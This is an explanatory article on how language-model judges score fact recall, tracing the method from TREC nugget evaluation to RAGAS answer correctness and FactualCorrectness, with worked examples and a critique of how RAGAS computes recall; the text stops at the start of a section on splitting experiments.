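# Fact-recall metrics scored by language models, such as RAGAS answer correctness, and how reliable they are

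## What a fact-recall score measures

A fact-recall score is the share of the facts expected in a good answer that a given answer contains. Developers use these scores to grade chatbots, search assistants and other systems that answer in free prose, where many wordings can be right. A language model now often does the grading. It lists the facts in a correct answer and checks whether the tested answer contains each one, and the score is calculated by counting the matches. RAGAS, an open-source library for evaluating systems that draw on retrieved documents, includes a well-known metric of this kind called "answer correctness", which combines recall with other factors.

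A question such as "In what year did Marie Curie die?" has one short answer, which a grader can mark right or wrong. Answers of a few sentences are much harder to grade, as Voorhees pointed out in *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*, because the grader must give partial credit. Two good answers may share few words or include different details. Even a single sentence can be partly right. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that 40% of the sentences in short biographies written by ChatGPT mixed supported and unsupported information.

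Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, argues against having experts give each answer a single overall mark. Scoring a long answer with one number is demanding, the number is hard to interpret afterwards, and annotators tend to shift their standards as they go. Separate decisions about each fact are easier to audit, since people who disagree about a score can trace the disagreement to a particular fact.

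Grading by facts starts from a *reference answer*, which the grader takes as correct and complete. The *response* is the text that the system under test produced. A *key fact* is one checkable piece of information that a good answer should contain (papers also say claim, statement or nugget). *Extraction* turns the reference answer, or a set of source documents, into a list of key facts. The *coverage check* then determines, for each key fact, whether the response contains it. A *judge model* is a language model that does either or both of these jobs.

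The coverage check usually tests for *entailment*. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. *LongRecall* (Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei, 2025) uses the example that Christopher Nolan directed the 2010 film *Inception*. A response that describes Nolan as a filmmaker is on topic but does not entail that fact. One text can also entail another without the reverse being true. For anyone who knows where Warsaw is, "born in Warsaw" entails "born in Poland", but "born in Poland" does not specify the city.

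### A worked example

A reference answer with four key facts might read: "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics and won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry." A system might respond: "Curie was a Polish-born physicist who won two Nobel Prizes, the first in 1903 for work on radiation and the second, in chemistry, eight years later. She died in 1934." Scoring this response by hand gives the following.

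| Key fact | Nearest match in the response | Strict credit | With half credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Warsaw | "Polish-born" | 0 | 0.5 |
| Born in 1867 | none | 0 | 0 |
| Shared the 1903 physics prize | "physicist"; "the first in 1903 for work on radiation" | 0 | 0.5 |
| Won the 1911 chemistry prize | "the second, in chemistry, eight years later" | 1 | 1 |
| Recall | | 1/4 | 2/4 |

Only the chemistry prize earns full credit. The response never gives the year 1911, but it puts the first prize in 1903 and the second eight years later, so the year follows. The physics prize doesn't earn full credit because the response neither names the field of the first prize nor mentions that Curie shared it. Strict recall is therefore 1/4. A grader who gives half credit each for Warsaw and the physics prize would score the same response 2/4.

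Both conventions are in use. In *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues (2024) give 1 for support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 otherwise. They also compute a strict variant that gives 0 for partial support, and their primary metric is strict. Min and colleagues avoid the partial label because its definition may be subjective, which may lower agreement between annotators. They prefer to split the text into smaller facts and ask a yes-or-no question about each. In the Curie reference, the fact about the physics prize would be split into the facts that she won a prize in 1903, that it was in physics and that it was shared. This would reduce the need for half credit, but it would also change the number of facts in the denominator, and therefore the score.

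*Keyword matching* is an alternative that takes less compute. It checks whether the response contains given strings, without judging meaning. With the keywords Warsaw, 1867, 1903, physics, 1911 and chemistry, the response scores 2/6, for "1903" and "chemistry" ("physicist" does not contain the string "physics"). This score lies between the two hand scores, but the string search counts 1903 regardless of what the response says happened that year, and misses 1911 although the response conveys that year.

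### Recall, precision and F1

*Fact recall* is the share of key facts that the response contains:

fact recall = key facts that the response contains ÷ all key facts in the reference answer

Ardestani and colleagues formalize this by scoring each reference fact 1 if a fact or set of facts in the response entails it, and 0 if not. Recall is the average of these scores. Allowing sets matters in cases like the 1911 prize, where no single statement in the response entails the reference fact.

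Recall alone does not penalise padding. As Voorhees observed, a system that returned its entire document collection would get perfect recall on every question. *Fact precision* supplies the missing half by starting from the response:

fact precision = statements in the response that the reference supports ÷ all statements in the response

One reasonable split of the Curie response yields seven statements: she was Polish-born, she was a physicist, she won two Nobel Prizes, the first came in 1903, the first was for work on radiation, the second was in chemistry eight years later, and she died in 1934. The reference supports four of them (her Polish birth, the two prizes, the date of the first and the chemistry prize), so precision is 4/7. A lenient grader would infer "physicist" from the reference's mention of a physics prize, which would raise precision to 5/7. The statements about radiation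 and her death are true, but the reference doesn't support them.

*F1* combines the two measures in a harmonic mean, which stays close to the smaller of them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

With a precision of 4/7, the Curie response has an F1 of about 0.35 under strict recall and about 0.53 when partial matches get half credit. This small scoring choice changes F1 by almost a fifth of the 0-to-1 scale.

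### From human assessors to language models

The method comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations of search and question-answering systems run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and is older than the language models that now apply it. The main task of the 2003 question-answering track had factoid, list and definition questions, according to NIST's *Proceedings*, and the organisers scored each type separately. Only the definition questions, such as "Who is Colin Powell?", needed a new method.

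Voorhees had tested fact counting beforehand in a pilot with 25 questions and eight sets of system responses. Two assessors first marked each response from 0 to 10 for content and for organisation. Their marks ranked the systems noticeably differently, largely because the assessors understood "organisation" differently. In a second round, each assessor listed "information nuggets", meaning facts that an assessor can mark as present or absent. The assessor then labelled as vital the nuggets that a good definition must contain, and checked every response for each nugget. This time the two rankings differed only in the order of two systems with almost equal scores. With only eight systems, the pilot was small, but it gave the organisers a reason to prefer counting facts to awarding marks.

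Precision was harder to measure because assessors found it unworkable to list every fact in a response. Voorhees used length as a crude substitute. A response was allowed 100 characters, not counting spaces, for each nugget it contained, and lost precision if it ran longer. Only vital nuggets counted towards recall. For "Who is Christopher Reeve?" an assessor listed six nuggets, three of them vital. One response contained two of the vital nuggets and one of the others, so its recall was 2/3 and its allowance was 300 characters. It was shorter than that, so its precision was 1.

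The final score was a weighted relative of F1:

F = (β² + 1) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall)

Setting β to 1 gives F1, and higher values favour recall. The pilot used 5, a value that Voorhees described as arbitrary, and the Reeve response comes out at about 0.68. TREC kept 5 in 2003 and went down to 3 in the next two years, as Lin and Demner-Fushman (2006) report in *Will Pyramids Built of Nuggets Topple Over?*

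The vital label was a weak point. On a question with a single vital nugget, a system scores zero unless it returns that fact. Lin and Demner-Fushman found that the median system scored zero on 22 of the 50 definition questions from 2003. They proposed asking several people which nuggets are vital and weighting each nugget by the number who call it vital.

They took that idea from summarisation, where Nenkova and Passonneau introduced the Pyramid method in *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* in 2004. Because no text has a single best summary, Nenkova and Passonneau collect several human summaries, mark the units of content in them, and weight each unit by the number of summaries that express it. In their example, four summaries of news reports all mention that two Libyans were accused of the Lockerbie bombing, so that unit weighs 4. Three give 1991 as the year of the indictment,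 so that unit weighs 3. A new summary's score is the total weight of its units divided by the highest total possible with the same number of units. A summary whose only unit is the 1991 date would score 3/4.

Grading against a single reference answer can make scores unreliable. In a study of the pyramid method, which scores a summary against the content of human-written summaries, a summary's score could vary by as much as 0.5 depending on which single human summary was used. The study concluded that stable scores needed at least five human summaries. Short factual answers probably vary less than summaries of news coverage, so the figure may not apply to them, but a metric that uses one reference per question still lacks the safeguard of multiple references.

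Language models have since taken over both of the assessor's steps, listing the facts and checking responses for them, as in the AutoNuggetizer framework that Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues built for TREC in 2024. A follow-up paper, *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025), stresses that the model matches by meaning, so a response can contain a listed fact without sharing a word with it. Dietz thinks people should decide which facts matter and leave only the matching to the model, because a model that shares training data or biases with the system it grades may give answers high scores merely for sounding like a language model's.

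### Reference answer, world and retrieved documents

Fact recall compares a response with a reference answer. Two other checks use a similar method of splitting and matching but measure different things.

FActScore (Min et al., 2023) breaks a response into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each, and computes the percentage that a source of knowledge about the world supports. Min and colleagues tested it on biographies, with Wikipedia as the source, and the ChatGPT of the time scored 58%. The metric measures precision but not recall, as they note, so a system can raise its score by writing less. If the example response were cut to "Curie was a physicist", it would score 100% on FActScore and have a strict recall of zero. FActScore would also credit the full response for saying that she died in 1934, since an encyclopaedia confirms it, but comparison with the reference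 answer gives no credit for that fact.

The other check is for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems, which retrieve documents before answering. It tests whether those documents support each statement in the response. If a retrieved page gave the year of Curie's death as 1935 and the response repeated it, the response would pass this check and still be wrong. A response can also contain every key fact and cite documents that support none of them. Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues left citations to a separate report, and their nugget scores do not account for invented statements.

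A high fact-recall score means that the response covers what the reference answer contains. The response may still add false claims, and the score is only as reliable as the reference. If the reference gives the wrong date, a response with the right date loses credit.

### Reliability and validity

Whether to trust a fact-recall score depends on its reliability and validity. *Reliability* means getting the same result when the measurement is repeated, and *validity* means measuring what was intended. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) links each property to a kind of error. Random errors reduce reliability by making repeated measurements differ, while systematic errors reduce validity by pushing scores away from the intended concept in the same way each time.

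Reliability is simpler to examine than validity, because an evaluator can score the same response again and compare the scores. This is test-retest reliability. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) defines it as also requiring that what is being measured has not changed between measurements. If a judge model gives the Curie response 1/4 on Monday and 2/4 on Tuesday, the response is the same, so the difference is error. Poor reliability also makes validity harder to assess, because it is unclear which score to compare with the truth.

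Checking a metric's validity requires an outside standard, usually human judgement. Chehbouni and colleagues caution that human judgements are often inconsistent because instructions are vague and annotators interpret the criteria differently, so a high correlation with them is weaker evidence than it looks. Yes-or-no decisions about single facts should be more consistent than marks for "fluency" or "quality", though the half-credit cases in the Curie example show that they can still be open to interpretation. Validity also depends on a clear definition of what is being measured. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on benchmarks for language models, found that key concepts often lack a good definition. "Answer correctness" can be criticised for the same reason, since many readers will take it to mean that the answer is true.

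A measure can be reliable without being valid. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, give the example of a thermometer stuck at one reading. They argue that a judge's verdict must stay the same after an edit that changes nothing relevant and must change after an edit that does. They tested seven judge models on deciding whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. At settings where the judges kept their verdict after about 94% of the irrelevant edits, they changed it after only 32% of the relevant ones. A test of consistency alone would have missed this problem. The numbers may be better for fact recall, since finding a date in a paragraph is a less subtle task.

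Keyword matching on the Curie response is a small example of this. The string search returns 2/6 on every run and always misses the year 1911, which the response conveys without writing it out.

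## How RAGAS computes answer correctness

Answer correctness in RAGAS is a score from 0 to 1 that combines two comparisons between a response and a reference answer. *Answer Correctness*, the metric's documentation page, calls them factual similarity and semantic similarity. For factual similarity, a judge model matches the statements in the two texts, and the library computes an F1 score from the counts. For semantic similarity, a separate model compares the full texts. The final score is a weighted average, with default weights of 0.75 for the F1 score and 0.25 for semantic similarity, according to RAGAS' *Metrics* reference.

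### Sorting the statements

The judge model receives the question, the response and the reference. It splits the response and the reference into statements and puts each statement into one of three classes. A *true positive* (TP) appears in both texts, a *false positive* (FP) appears only in the response, and a *false negative* (FN) appears only in the reference. These labels depend only on whether the two texts match, so a factually correct statement in the response is a false positive if the reference leaves it out.

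The RAGAS documentation gives the example of the reference "Einstein was born in 1879 in Germany" and the response "Einstein was born in Spain in 1879". The year is a true positive, Spain is a false positive and Germany is a false negative.

In an early version of the library, one prompt covered both splitting the texts into statements and sorting the statements into classes. Panic (2024) quotes it in *Ragas Evaluation*, a walk-through of the library's metrics. The prompt instructs the judge to put each statement in exactly one class, to check only whether statements are present, and not to interpret what either text means. But one of the prompt's examples is looser. The question is what powers the sun and what its primary function is. The response wrongly attributes the sun's power to nuclear fission and gives its primary function as providing light to the solar system. According to the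 reference, the power comes from fusion, and the energy provides heat and light. The example counts "The sun's primary function is to provide light" as a true positive, although the reference never mentions a primary function. Whether a judge model accepts such a match would therefore depend on whether it imitates the example or follows the instruction.

Later versions use a separate prompt to split the response into statements. RAGAS' *Metrics* reference from before late October 2024 lists the same splitting prompt for answer correctness and for faithfulness, a metric that checks responses against retrieved documents. *RAGAS 공식 문서(docs) 파악하기* (청귤파파, 2024), a Korean blogger's guide to the documentation, quotes the instruction to break each sentence into one or more statements that make sense on their own and contain no pronouns. "She died in 1934" would become "Marie Curie died in 1934",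 so that the judge can check it without the rest of the response.

### From counts to F1

The library then calculates F1 from the three counts:

F1 = TP ÷ (TP + 0.5 × (FP + FN))

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision, TP ÷ (TP + FP), and recall, TP ÷ (TP + FN), which simplifies to TP ÷ (TP + 0.5 × (FP + FN)). The Einstein response has one true positive, one false positive and one false negative, so its F1 is 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.5. The response about the sun has one true positive, two false positives and five false negatives, so its F1 is 1 ÷ 4.5, or about 0.22.

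The other example in the prompt that Panic quotes is about the boiling point of water. The response, "The boiling point of water is 100 degrees Celsius at sea level", answers the question correctly and completely. The reference adds that this equals 212 degrees Fahrenheit and that the boiling point can change with altitude. That makes one true positive and two false negatives, so F1 is 0.5, the same as for the answer that puts Einstein's birth in the wrong country.

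The formula also penalizes a true statement that is absent from the reference as much as a false one. Suppose a response gives only the year of Einstein's birth. It has one true positive and one false negative, for an F1 of 0.67. Adding that he was born in Spain creates a false positive and lowers the score to 0.5. Adding that he played the violin, which is true but not in the reference, has the same effect. Replacing a correct fact with a wrong one lowers the score more than adding a true fact to a complete answer, but only because the missing fact counts as a false negative. The formula has no separate penalty for contradicting the reference. For example, "Born in 1879 in Germany" scores 1. Adding the violin lowers the score to 0.8, while changing Germany to Spain lowers it to 0.5.

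This makes the metric sensitive to gaps in the reference. A second question in the RAGAS documentation is about who has won the most Super Bowls, and the reference answer is the New England Patriots, with a record six wins. The Pittsburgh Steelers have also won six. A response that named both teams would be more accurate than the reference, but RAGAS would count the statement about the Steelers as a false positive.

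### The similarity term

The remaining quarter of the score comes from *embeddings*. An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. The training of such models pushes texts with similar meanings towards similar directions. RAGAS embeds the response and the reference and takes the cosine of the angle between the two arrows:

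similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two lists, a · b is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the arrows. The result is 1 for arrows that point the same way and 0 for arrows at right angles. Panic notes that the cosine can in principle go down to −1. This step doesn't use a judge model or identify individual facts.

The documentation's first Super Bowl example makes the effect visible. The reference is "The first superbowl was held on January 15, 1967", and the response differs only in writing "Jan" for "January". With OpenAI's GPT-4o mini as judge and text-embedding-3-small as embedding model, RAGAS reports a score of 0.95. If every fact matched, the F1 was 1, and the similarity must have been about 0.8:

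0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.95

It is safe to assume that every statement matched. Even with perfect similarity, a score of 0.95 requires an F1 of about 0.93. A response with one unmatched statement needs at least seven matched ones to reach that F1, and a sentence giving one date doesn't contain that many.

So a correct response can lose 0.05 for an abbreviation. The similarity term also gives wrong responses some credit. If the response had given the year as 1968 and the judge had treated the date as one statement, the F1 would have been 0. The sentence's embedding would still be close to the reference's, and a similarity of 0.8 would give a score of 0.2. Scores on this question therefore run from roughly 0.2 to 0.95 rather than from 0 to 1. This range will differ between questions, which makes averages harder to interpret.

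The documentation presents the Einstein response as an example of low correctness, but with the same similarity of 0.8 it would score 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.575. The actual score may be higher, since the response and the reference answer share almost all their words. The response would pass if the pass mark were 0.5.

Users can change how similarity affects the score. Setting the weights to 1 for F1 and 0 for similarity leaves only the F1, and the RAGAS release notes include a change that makes embeddings optional. Users can also set a threshold that rounds the similarity to 0 or 1. At a threshold of 0.5, the Super Bowl response would score 1, but the minimum score for wrong responses on the same topic would rise to 0.25.

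### Scoring the Curie response

A fairly literal judge might sort the statements in the Curie response and its reference answer, which has four key facts, like this.

| Statement | Found in | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Curie was Polish-born | response | FP |
| Curie was a physicist | response | FP |
| Curie won two Nobel Prizes | response | TP |
| Her first prize came in 1903, for work on radiation | response | FP |
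| Her second prize, in chemistry, came eight years later | response | TP |
| Curie died in 1934 | response | FP |
| Curie was born in Warsaw | reference | FN |
| Curie was born in 1867 | reference | FN |
| Curie shared the 1903 physics prize | reference | FN |

The 1911 chemistry prize has no row of its own because the response covers it. This judge accepts the eight-year gap because it follows from dates in the reference, but rejects "Polish-born" because inferring it takes outside knowledge of where Warsaw is. The whole statement about 1903 fails because the judge doesn't split it and the reference doesn't mention radiation.

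With two true positives, four false positives and three false negatives, F1 is 2 ÷ 5.5, or about 0.36. If the similarity is 0.8, the final score is 0.75 × 0.36 + 0.25 × 0.8, or about 0.47.

The hand count that split the same response into seven statements listed the year 1903 separately from the work on radiation and treated "Polish-born" as correct. The reference therefore supported four of the seven statements, which gives an F1 of 0.57 and a final score of 0.63. That score is 0.16 higher than the one from the other count, although both readings are defensible.

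The response's fact recall is 1/4 under strict credit, and neither number measures it. The score can also change while recall stays the same. Deleting the sentence about Curie's death raises the literal judge's F1 to 0.4 and the final score to 0.5, if the similarity stays the same. Cutting the response down to "Curie won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry" also leaves one true positive and three false negatives, so F1 is 0.4 and recall is still 1/4. A developer therefore can't tell from the default score how much of the expected content a system delivers.

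### The beta setting

RAGAS has a setting, beta, that works like the β in the formula that TREC used for definition questions. Albuquerque (2024), who worked at the Brazilian bank Itaú and used RAGAS to evaluate its chatbot, contributed it in *This commit implements the F-beta score metric*. In terms of the three counts, the formula is:

F-beta = (1 + β²) × TP ÷ ((1 + β²) × TP + β² × FN + FP)

Beta defaults to 1, and values below 1 favour precision. The boiling-point response has perfect precision but omits two of the reference's facts, so its F-score falls from 0.5 to 0.38 at a beta of 2 and rises to 0.71 at a beta of 0.5. Beta hardly affects the Curie response's F-score, because its precision (2/6) and its recall by this formula (2/5) are close together. The score is 0.36 at the default and 0.38 at a beta of 2.

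A very high beta brings the F-score close to recall but doesn't remove the similarity term. It also introduces a problem with how RAGAS counts recall, which is easiest to see in a second metric.

### FactualCorrectness

Since version 0.2, the library has also offered FactualCorrectness, a metric with no similarity term. According to RAGAS' *Factual Correctness* page, the judge model breaks the response and the reference into claims, then finds the overlap using natural language inference (deciding whether one text entails another). The *mode* setting selects precision, recall or F1 (the default). In the documentation's example, the response says that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and the reference adds that it is 1,000 feet tall. Precision is 1 and F1 is 0.67. Recall mode would give 0.5.

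FactualCorrectness also takes different inputs from answer correctness. The RAGAS documentation lists only the response and the reference answer as required, not the question. This could make very short answers hard to score. For example, "Berlin" fully answers a question about Germany's capital, but without the question it makes no claim that a judge could check.

Each entailment verdict is yes or no, so a statement can't get half credit. In the prompt that 청귤파파 quotes, the judge is told to give a statement a 1 if it "can be directly inferred" from the other text and a 0 if not. Under an earlier wording, which Panic quotes from the faithfulness metric, the judge accepted statements it could verify from the text. The newer wording sounds stricter and might well change the verdict on a case like Warsaw and Poland.

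Two more settings control how the judge model splits the texts. *Atomicity* is how finely it divides a sentence. In the RAGAS documentation, a sentence describing Einstein as a German theoretical physicist who developed relativity and contributed to quantum mechanics becomes three claims at high atomicity and stays whole at low atomicity. *Coverage* is how much of the sentence's content the claims must preserve. A sentence calling Charles Babbage a mathematician, philosopher, inventor and mechanical engineer gives four claims when both settings are high. When both are low, the output mentions only that he was a mathematician and an inventor.

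Both settings default to low, although the developers recommend high values for detailed analysis. With the defaults, a response that never mentions Babbage's philosophy or engineering could get full recall, because the list no longer includes those facts. Low atomicity can also lower the score, since a response must support the whole Einstein sentence to get any credit for it.

### A recall that mixes two units

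The RAGAS documentation defines recall in FactualCorrectness as TP ÷ (TP + FN). That is the standard formula, but the two counts come from different texts. TP is the number of claims *in the response* that the reference supports. FN is the number of claims *in the reference* that the response lacks. Written out, the documented formula is:

documented recall = supported response claims ÷ (supported response claims + missing reference claims)

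Fact recall, by contrast, counts only reference claims. If the response misses any reference claim, the two measures agree only when the number of supported response claims equals the number of covered reference claims. They agree in the documentation's Eiffel Tower example because one response claim matches one reference claim.

Documented recall and fact recall differ on the Curie response. With the literal judge's verdicts, two response claims have support and three reference facts are missing, so documented recall is 2/5, even though the reference has only four facts. The response covers one of those four, so fact recall is 1/4. With the seven-statement split, four response claims have support and documented recall rises to 4/7, although the response covers no more of the reference than before.

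Repetition has a similar effect. If a response stated only the 1911 chemistry prize, in k different ways, and the judge model counted each version as a separate claim, documented recall would be k ÷ (k + 3). Three versions would give 0.5 and nine would give 0.75, while fact recall would stay at 1/4.

Documented recall can also be too low. At low atomicity, the response "Curie, who was born in Warsaw in 1867, died in 1950" may count as a single claim, which fails because of the death date. No response claim is then supported, so documented recall is 0, even though the response covers two of the four reference facts.

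The same problem affects F1. The Curie response has a precision of 4/7 and a fact recall of 1/4, so its F1 should be 0.35, but the documented formula gives 0.57. Answer correctness has a similar but less clear-cut weakness, because its documentation defines a true positive as a statement present in both texts without saying which text's statements to count.

RAGAS already makes the comparisons needed to compute proper recall. Its FactualCorrectness metric runs two independent checks, according to an automated code review of a proposal to roughly halve the metric's running time (vignesh14052002, 2025). One breaks the response into claims and verifies them against the reference, and the other breaks the reference into claims and verifies them against the response. The second check gives a verdict on each reference claim, and fact recall is the share of those verdicts that are positive.

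A user can get this number without changing the software by swapping the inputs in precision mode. Precision mode normally returns the share of the response's claims that the reference answer supports. Passing the reference answer as the response and the response as the reference makes it return the share of the reference's claims that the response supports, which is 1/4 in the Curie case.

### What the original RAGAS paper tested

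The original RAGAS, which its creators presented in 2023, did not include answer correctness. It evaluated retrieval-augmented systems without human-written reference answers, using three metrics. Faithfulness is the share of the response's statements that follow from the retrieved documents. Answer relevance is how well the response fits the question, regardless of whether it is true. Context relevance is whether the retrieved passages contain only what the question needs. The creators compared these metrics with human judgements on WikiEval, a dataset they had built from Wikipedia pages. 청귤파파 compares the paper's metrics with the later documentation.

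RAGAS later added metrics that need a reference answer, and GovTech Singapore's *RAG Evaluation* gives answer correctness as an example. The earlier WikiEval results show that a judge model could split text into statements and check them, which answer correctness also requires. But they don't cover the matching against a reference answer or the weighted average, so they aren't evidence for the metric as a whole.

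RAGAS also has a metric named answer accuracy, which is easily confused with answer correctness. The RAGAS reference gives a correlation of about 0.92 between answer accuracy and human judges for the best judge model. Answer accuracy averages the results of two judge prompts and doesn't count facts, so this figure doesn't apply to answer correctness or FactualCorrectness.

### Comparing scores across versions

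The published definition of answer correctness has been stable. RAGAS' *Answer Correctness* page for version 0.1.21 has the same Einstein example and F1 formula as the current page, and the default weights were already 0.75 and 0.25. However, the prompts behind the formula have changed several times, so two papers that cite the same formula may have measured answer correctness differently.

The separate splitting prompt was the first of these changes and was in place by version 0.1.21. The developers rewrote all the prompts for version 0.2, according to RAGAS' *Migration from v0.1 to v0.2*. They also began to recommend choosing a judge model for each metric, partly to avoid confusion about which model was used for which task. Older published scores may be affected by this confusion, because a paper may name a model without making clear that it was the judge. The beta setting followed in October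 2024, and its default leaves the formula unchanged.

RAGAS' *Migration from v0.3 to v0.4* describes another new prompt system and a new programming interface in version 0.4. Metrics now return an object that holds the score and sometimes an explanation, and answer correctness takes an input named "reference" instead of "ground_truths". These interface changes break old code but shouldn't change scores. The new prompts might change scores, and so might custom prompts. The guide encourages custom prompts and says that adding examples from the user's own field improves accuracy by 10–20%.

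The embedding model is easier to overlook. If the user doesn't specify one, the older evaluation function picks one from the judge's provider, according to the RAGAS documentation, which gives Gemini and Google as an example. A team that switches its judge from an OpenAI model to Gemini may therefore change both parts of the score at once. If the new embedding model typically gave similarities of 0.9 instead of 0.8, scores would typically rise by 0.025, even if the responses and the judge's verdicts stayed the same.

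## How key facts are extracted, and how the list changes the score

The list of key facts sets the denominator of a fact-recall score. Two evaluators can run the same judge model on the same responses and report different scores because one has a longer list or has divided the same content into facts differently.

### Lists from one reference answer

RAGAS takes its list from a single reference answer. Similarly, *FreshStack* (2025), a benchmark for searching technical documents, has GPT-4o list the key facts from a question and its answer on the programmers' forum Stack Overflow. This takes little work, but the list can contain only what one person thought to write.

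RAGChecker, an evaluation framework from Amazon, also starts from one reference answer. Its extractor splits a text into claims, and its checker decides whether a text entails a given claim (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024, *RAGCHECKER*). Both run on the open model Llama 3 70B. The framework extracts claims from the reference and the response, and checks each set against the other text. Recall is the share of reference claims that the response entails, and precision is the share of response claims that the reference entails.

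This recall counts only reference claims, so a response can't raise it by repeating a fact in new words. The formula in the RAGAS documentation does allow this. The Curie response scores 1/4, the same as in the strict hand count.

RAGChecker also uses the list to locate failures. It checks which reference claims appear in the retrieved documents, and then how many of those claims reached the response. Suppose the retrieved documents contained three of the four Curie facts, including the one that the response covers. Of the three missing facts, the search step failed to find one, and the model that wrote the response left out the other two.

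Ru and colleagues assembled this benchmark's 4,162 questions from existing datasets. In six of the ten subject areas, they used GPT-4 to expand short answers into long reference answers. Any detail GPT-4 added would count as much as the original answer.

### AutoNuggetizer: a list from many documents

Many questions have no single good answer to extract facts from, so the AutoNuggetizer framework, which Pradeep and colleagues used at TREC 2024, builds its list from a pool of relevant documents. GPT-4o extracts the facts, labels them and checks which ones an answer covers.

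1. The framework keeps the documents that are at least "related" to the question. Either NIST assessors or a language-model tool called UMBRELA make that judgement.
2. GPT-4o starts with an empty list and works through the documents in turns. In each turn it sees the question, the current list and some further passages, and returns an updated list. The prompt asks for facts of 1 to 12 words, without redundancy, in decreasing order of importance, and for no more than 30 of them.
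3. A second prompt, with up to 10 facts at a time, has the model label each fact "vital" (a good answer must contain it) or "okay" (worth having but not essential).
4. The framework sorts the facts by importance and keeps the first 20. This usually removes a few okay facts, and sometimes vital ones if there are more than 20.
5. For the coverage check, a third prompt shows the model the question, one response and up to 10 facts. The model marks each fact as supported, partially supported or not supported, and gives no explanation.

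Pradeep and colleagues then compute two scores for each response:

All Strict = facts with full support ÷ all facts on the list

Vital Strict = vital facts with full support ÷ all vital facts on the list

A system's overall score is its average across questions, and Vital Strict is the main metric. If the two Nobel Prizes in the Curie example were labeled vital and the two birth facts okay, the response would score 1/4 on All Strict and 1/2 on Vital Strict.

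The extraction prompt gives the model a lot of discretion in choosing facts. It includes the instruction to "prefer nuggets that provide more interesting information", which may not be the information the user needs.

One TREC question asked how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade. Pradeep and colleagues show how one response was checked against five sample facts from a machine-made list and five from a list that an assessor edited. The response fully supports two of the five machine-made facts, both among the four labelled vital, so on this sample it has an All Strict score of 0.4 and a Vital Strict score of 0.5. It fully supports only one of the five edited facts, but that is the only vital one, so the scores on that sample are 0.2 and 1. Splitting explains part of the difference, because the edited list has separate facts, labelled okay, for the sale of war captives, of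 criminals and of debtors, and the response gets credit for none of them. But the checkers also differed, with GPT-4o checking the first set and a human checking the second.

### Human lists and machine drafts

NIST assessors wrote lists of key facts from scratch for 20 of the TREC 2024 questions, taking about 2.5 hours per question. For another 36, they edited machine drafts, taking about an hour per question. At these rates, covering all 301 test questions would take roughly 750 hours from scratch or 300 hours with drafts.

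Pradeep and colleagues deliberately made the drafts too long, with 30 facts each and no importance labels. Assessors could add, delete or combine facts while consulting the relevant documents. The final lists had about 14 facts whether or not assessors started from a draft, compared with 18 or 19 on the fully automatic lists. On the 20 questions with handwritten lists, assessors labeled 59% of their facts vital, while GPT-4o labeled 70% of its own that way.

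Pradeep and colleagues take the hour of editing as a sign that assessors weren't just approving the draft. Dietz is more worried about anchoring, the tendency to accept a machine's proposal when you see it before forming your own view. Both could be right, because an assessor might spend an hour improving the wording of 30 facts without thinking of any the draft left out.

In Dietz's alternative, a prototype annotation tool, an expert first reads system outputs in random order, with the systems' names hidden, and highlights passages or types notes about what matters. A language model may then rewrite a note as a clear, self-contained question, but may not propose new content. The expert marks each item as "must have", "should have" or "avoid". "Avoid" is for wrong or off-topic information, which ordinary recall doesn't penalise.

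The tool also previews which outputs would match a given wording. Dietz notes that a very specific fact may match nothing, while a very generic one won't distinguish good systems from each other. The design seems sensible, but Dietz reports no experiment comparing the tool's lists with those from drafts.

### Granularity as hidden weighting

Evaluators who agree on a list's content may still divide it differently. Suppose one response gives only Curie's birthplace and birth year, and another gives only her two prizes.

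| How the reference is divided | Birth details only | Prizes only |
|---|---|---|
| Four separate facts | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Birthplace and year merged | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| The two prizes merged | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The responses tie on the first list, and each wins on one of the others. Every fact counts equally, so a topic's weight is the number of facts it is split into, even if nobody intended that.

Merging facts can also make a partial answer's score too low or too high. A response that gives only Warsaw gets 1/4 on the first list, but a strict judge would give it nothing on the second. Judges are not always strict, however. In an error analysis, *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that models repeatedly accepted unsplit, multi-part claims when the evidence supported only part of them.

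Length limits in the prompt can influence whether a model combines facts or lists them separately. AutoNuggetizer's 12-word limit allows either "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867" or two shorter facts. *An Efficient Rubric-based Generative Verifier for Search-Augmented LLMs* (2025) uses a prompt that calls for sentences of about 10 to 20 words. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" has only six, so following this prompt favors combining it with another fact.

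Splitting a sentence into claims has no natural stopping point. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example of a sentence saying that California and New York banned plastic bags, which can be split into one claim per state, or further into claims such as "California exists". In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), human annotators and ChatGPT produced different numbers of claims for 66 of 277 sentences, and ChatGPT produced more for 48 of those. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) adds that a fixed prompt may work poorly across texts with different densities of facts, because it tends to split them all to a similar degree.

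### Experiments on splitting

Most experiments on splitting come from fact-checking, where a model splits a response into pieces and checks them against a source. These experiments measure precision or the accuracy of verdicts, so they provide only indirect evidence about fact recall.

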